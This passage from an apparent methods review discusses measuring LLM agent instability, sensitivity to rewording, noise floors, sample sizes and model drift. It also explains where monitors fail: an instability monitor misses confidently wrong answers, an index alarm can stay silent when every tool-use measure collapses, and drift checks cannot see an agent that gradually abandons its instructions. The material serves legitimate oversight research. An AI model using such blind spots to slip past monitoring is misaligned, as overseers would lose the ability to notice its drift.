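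The main comparison uses 300 school mathematics problems and two small models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher instability strength than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figure was 66% to 74%, depending on the temperature.

Longer answers have more chances to reach a high maximum, so the researchers capped answers at 128 tokens and repeated the analysis with only the first 50. With those 50 tokens, the figures at temperature 0 were 61% for Qwen and 67% for Llama. The signal therefore doesn't only reflect length, but it is too weak to judge an individual answer.

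It is doubtful whether the signal measures instability. For the Llama model, the change term Dₜ alone scored about 52%, hardly better than guessing, because its maximum was nearly the same in every run. This is probably because neighbouring positions in a sentence usually need different words, so the two lists of options barely overlap. If Dₜ is close to 0.69 most of the time, the sum is roughly the entropy plus a constant. The method then mainly detects moments when the next token is uncertain, which may be useful but does not measure how a small difference grows.

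The researchers also found that accuracy was related to the timing of the peak. In a separate set of 100 runs, answers were correct in 46% of the 57 runs that peaked in the first quarter, but in only two of the 14 runs that peaked in the second half (14%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 43%). A similar pattern appeared when they located the peak within a fixed early window, so the lack of time to recover after a late peak doesn't fully explain the difference.

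On ReClor, a logical reasoning test with very few correct answers in this setup, the relationship reversed, and correct answers were associated with higher instability. The researchers explain that most errors there were "stable but wrong". A monitor based on instability would not flag a model that was confidently mistaken.

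## What can be measured more reliably, and with how many runs?

An operator can test whether small changes alter an agent's decisions by counting how often they do. This requires no embedding, fitting window or theory of hidden states. The operator can also detect drift without estimating an exponent, by comparing samples of behaviour from different times.

### Counting changed decisions

The decision-change rate applies to tasks that end in a decision, such as whether to approve a loan. The agent runs once with the original prompt and once with a version that ought to make no difference. The rate is the share of such pairs in which the decisions differ.

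If the true rate is p, an estimate from n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. If no pair differs, the highest plausible rate is the p that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The same formulas apply to the share of single runs that choose a given option.

| Independent pairs or runs | 95% margin for a rate near one half | Upper bound if no changes occur (one-sided 95%) |
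|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 14% |
| 59 | ±13 points | 5% |
| 96 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 299 | ±6 points | 1% |

So an agent whose decision never changed in 20 pairs might still change it one time in seven. Comparing every run with every other doesn't help much, because the 190 pairs formed from 20 runs share runs and carry far less information than 190 independent pairs.

Shimao and colleagues report a similar quantity for their committees, called decision fragility. It is one minus the share of a case's 20 versions that received the most common recommendation, so a fragility of 0.60 means that only 40% of the versions received it. The researchers also had the same agents judge each case once, without discussion. Fragility was often lower in these individual judgments, especially in scenarios on health, income and climate, though not in every setting. This is some evidence that discussion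 amplifies the effect of differences in wording.

### Identical reruns as a control

A decision that changes after an edit might have changed anyway. *TriEx* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, edited the agents' beliefs about other players and found that their choices changed about as often as between identical reruns. The edits still had an effect, because they shifted choices in a consistent direction, unlike the reruns. Without the reruns, a reader would have attributed all the changes to the edits.

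The choice of measure for rerun noise also matters. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* divides the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, this share was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini with identical prompts and 0.57 with slightly reworded ones. The paper treats the share as roughly the chance that a second call gives a different answer, which can be badly wrong. If 30 runs split evenly between two answers, the share is 0.07, yet two runs disagree about half the time. The share of pairs of runs with different answers avoids this problem. The paper's other main measure, word overlap, misses changes in meaning that take only a word or two, such as an added "not".

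In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared rerunning prompts with rewording them on 150 tasks that require a model to call a software function correctly. They ran each original prompt ten times at temperature 0 and each of four harmless rewordings five times. They report that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning.

That comparison mixes two scales. The rerun figure is the variation in an average over 150 tasks, while the rewording figure is the variation in single-task results, which would be about 12 times larger even if rewording had no effect. Their published figures allow a comparison on one scale, the share of tasks whose result differs between two runs:

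| Model | Identical prompts | Two different wordings (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Rewording has a visible effect on two of the models but not on the larger Llama model. Even 3.4% is only about five tasks out of 150. Each task is a single exchange, so the result may not hold for long runs in which each step builds on the last.

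The noise floor differs a lot between models, so it has to be measured by rerunning each agent. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.37% of 4,116 results flipped between two runs, but the number of flips ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

A high noise floor can also hide an effect. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measured how often agents succeeded on all three of three attempts, with and without cosmetic changes to their environment. The changes lowered this rate from 61% to 56% for Claude, a statistically significant drop. Kimi's rate was 36% either way, because the agent was already inconsistent without the changes.

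Comparing two rates takes more runs than estimating one. Suppose identical reruns change the decision in 10% of pairs and edited prompts change it in 25%. An analyst needs about 100 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 20 of each, the standard error of the difference is 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the 15-point difference itself.

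### More runs or more tasks?

These sample sizes assume independent results, but repeated runs of one task tend to agree with each other. If an analyst runs each task m times and the results for one task have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 100 runs spread over 10 tasks are worth about 18 independent runs, while 100 runs spread over 50 tasks are worth about 67. For a rate near one half, the margin falls from ±23 to ±12 points at no extra cost in runs.

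*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem and prompt. The median was 0.74, which made a model's 495 runs equivalent to about 125 independent ones. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals that were half as wide as they should be for claims about new problems, but twice as wide as they should be for claims about those 99 problems alone.

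Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the typical model's interval for new problems by only 14%, because about 80% of problems came out the same way in all five runs. The models ran at temperature 0.3, and a higher temperature might make reruns more useful. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem to measure the correlation, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems, which for an agent means more scenarios.

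### Distance after a fixed number of steps

Some agents don't end with a clear decision, and some operators care about how a task gets done. They can choose a horizon in advance, such as message 50, and measure how much further apart edited and unedited runs are than reruns of the same prompt:

excess = (average distance between an edited and an unedited run) − ½ · (average distance between two unedited runs + average distance between two edited runs)

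If an edited and an unedited run are 0.33 apart on average and two runs of the same prompt are 0.28 apart, the excess is 0.05. If single distances have a standard deviation of 0.1, a simple comparison needs about 60 pairs of each kind to detect that excess. Detecting an excess of 0.02 takes about 390 pairs of each kind.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sequences of actions, using similarities instead of distances. In one experiment, coding agents had to fetch a bug's description from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. For an agent built on Kimi K2, the similarity to the original runs was 0.93 for the choice of tools but only 0.55 for their order. The agent solved only about a quarter of the tasks in this condition, but the pass rate alone would not have shown that the order of steps had changed more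 than the choice of tools.

Their other test checks whether an agent is perfectly consistent, and it rejected this hypothesis in every experiment on edit strength. The rejections provide little information, because a single pair of runs with different results disproves perfect consistency.

The distance between runs at one horizon doesn't show how that distance developed, and it has the same weaknesses as the distance measure. The first-divergence time doesn't require embeddings, but sampled runs usually differ in wording within a few tokens, long before anyone knows whether the difference matters.

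### Has the model behind the agent changed?

Drift needs a comparison over time. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a program that checks whether a commercial model still answers as it used to. It works as follows:

1. Send a fixed set of prompts many times, 800 requests in all, and turn the first token of each response into a vector. The collected vectors are a fingerprint.
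2. Take another fingerprint a few hours later and compute the energy distance between the two for each prompt. This is twice the excess defined above, with old and new responses in place of unedited and edited runs. Add up the results.
3. Pool the old and new responses to each prompt, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the total. Repeat many times. The share of random splits with a total at least as large as the real one is the p-value.
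4. Combine the evidence from successive fingerprints, using a method that allows for repeated checking, and report a change when it passes a threshold.

Suppose a model used to answer yes to a prompt half the time and now does so 80% of the time, and the distance between two answers is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An old and a new answer differ half the time, but so do two old answers, so the raw distance between old and new answers doesn't show the change. Two new answers differ only 32% of the time. The energy distance is therefore 2 · 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18, and it would be zero if the proportions had stayed the same.

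In tests on a controlled server, the program detected each of four changes at the next fingerprint: a switch to another model family, a new model version, different serving software and a less precise number format. It needed 18 fingerprints, or about 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. There were no false alarms, but five kinds of change are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. On live services in November 2025, the program found no changes in Kimi K2 as served by its developer, Moonshot, but it registered a change at nearly every fingerprint from another provider.

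Because Leshin and colleagues use only the first token of each response, the program can miss an update that alters only the later steps of a task. It also tests fresh conversations, so it can't detect an agent that gradually abandons its instructions while the model stays the same.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need far fewer requests, because they look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. They call these border inputs. With two candidate tokens, the leading one has probability

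1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where g is its lead in score and T is the temperature. At T = 0.01, a tie gives each token 50%. If a small update to the model gives one of them a lead of 0.05, its probability rises to 99.3%. If the lead was 1 to begin with, the same update has no visible effect. Near-ties let tiny disturbances redirect a committee's text, and here they make tiny changes to a model detectable.

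The method finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later collects three new answers to each. An unchanged 50–50 prompt gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so three answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. But five such prompts would all give identical answers in only about one in 1,000 checks.

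In tests on open-weight models, a randomly chosen changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best black-box method managed 61% at the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial services. Over 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 services showed a lasting change. One of these changes was a switch to an entirely different model, which the provider's public changelog confirmed.

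The method wouldn't work on a server that always returned the same answer, because it would have no border inputs. On other servers, the analyst may have to search for new border inputs after every change. A positive result also doesn't show whether the change affects anything the user cares about.

### Drift during a task

To measure drift within a conversation, analysts have to separate it from the effect of length. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) does this with conversations in which a user gradually revises a request. Models scored 0.47 on these and 0.78 when they got the final request in a single turn. They scored 0.73 in a control of the same length, where the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed it, so length alone explains little of the loss.

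Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compare a model's token probabilities at each turn with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. In their short conversations, the divergence levelled off, and reminding the model of the goal lowered the level. They infer a restoring force because high divergence tended to be followed by a fall. But noise produces this pattern too, since an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. The method also needs token probabilities, which providers often withhold.

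For the Agent Stability Index, Rath takes an agent's first 20 interactions as a baseline and computes the twelve measures over rolling windows of 50. An alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The three measures of tool use have a combined weight of 0.25. If all three fell from 1 to 0 while the other nine stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75 and the alarm would not go off. Because Rath tested the index only in simulation, nobody knows how often the alarm would be right about a real agent. Operators would do better to track the twelve measures separately, each with its own baseline.

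*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes an Intent Drift Score that combines signals of meaning, structure and timing. Its correlation with human ratings was above 0.82. The score is "prefix-monotone", meaning it moves in only one direction as the conversation gets longer, so it can't reflect an agent's return to the task after a detour. It can also move further in longer conversations. If human raters also see more drift in long conversations, part of the correlation may reflect length, which could be tested by comparing conversations of equal length. An operator also can't tell from a correlation which score should trigger an intervention, or how many false alarms to expect.

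### What a credible exponent would require

None of these measures gives a growth rate. A researcher who wants to report an agent's growth rate as an exponent has to rule out the other explanations for a rising curve.

The measurement should start from states that the agent reaches during real tasks. The researcher saves each state and replays it unedited before trying any edits, as Shimao and Khern-am-nuai did. On a commercial service, where exact replays may be impossible, pairs of identical restarts serve as a control group, with as many pairs as each edit gets. Regular checks with border inputs would help detect whether the provider changed the model during the experiment.

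Edits of several sizes are essential, but a bigger edit to a text isn't always a bigger disturbance. When Raj and colleagues added unused code to a repository, a medium amount did less harm than a small amount. Numbers are easier to scale. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) plans an experiment that multiplies the numbers in tool outputs by random factors with a spread of 1%, 5% or 10%, and counts how often the final output changes. A researcher can halve a numerical edit exactly, at least on the input side, and check whether each halving delays divergence by the same amount, as exponential growth predicts.

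The researcher should choose the fitting window from pilot runs, publish it before the main experiment, and leave the pilot runs out of the analysis. The exponential curve must then predict new runs better than a straight line, square-root growth, movement towards different end points, or a sudden jump. Telling exponential growth from square-root growth takes about 100 independent pairs if growth in each half of rounds 3 to 20, measured on the logarithmic scale, varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 and the two halves vary independently.

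Null models show how often the whole procedure goes wrong. The researcher simulates each rival process with the same number of runs and a similar amount of noise, then applies the same fitting program. If a third of the simulated random walks pass every check the agent passed, the agent's result is weak evidence. Unlike the surrogate data described earlier, these simulations don't require a stationary record.

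Researchers should also test the method on a system with a known exponent, converted to text. For example, the Lorenz system has an exponent of 0.05 per sample when sampled every 0.055 units of time. A template can turn each sample into a sentence reporting the three variables, and the researcher can then embed the sentences and fit a slope as for the agent. With cosine distance, which doubles the slope, the result should be near 0.10. If the template rounds each variable to a hundredth of its range, smaller differences will vanish, and the differences that remain can double fewer than seven times before they reach the full range. A stable system with added noise should go through the same steps, to check that its estimated exponent isn't positive. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient, since an agent's free text is much less regular than a template.

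The confidence interval should come from resampling scenarios, then runs within each scenario, and repeating the complete fit each time. Shimao and colleagues resample only the runs, so their intervals apply only to the scenario they tested. A large number of trials can also cover few cases. The 5,120 nudges that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai made at narrow margins all come from ten token positions, and they warn that their intervals don't extend to new prompts or models. Resampling also draws some runs twice, so the program has to skip pairs of a run and its own copy, because their distance is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

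A modest version with 20 scenarios, three sizes of edit plus identical restarts, and five pairs for each combination needs 400 pairs, or 800 runs. That is twice as many runs as the comparison of decision-change rates above, not counting the pilot, and it covers only one version of one agent.
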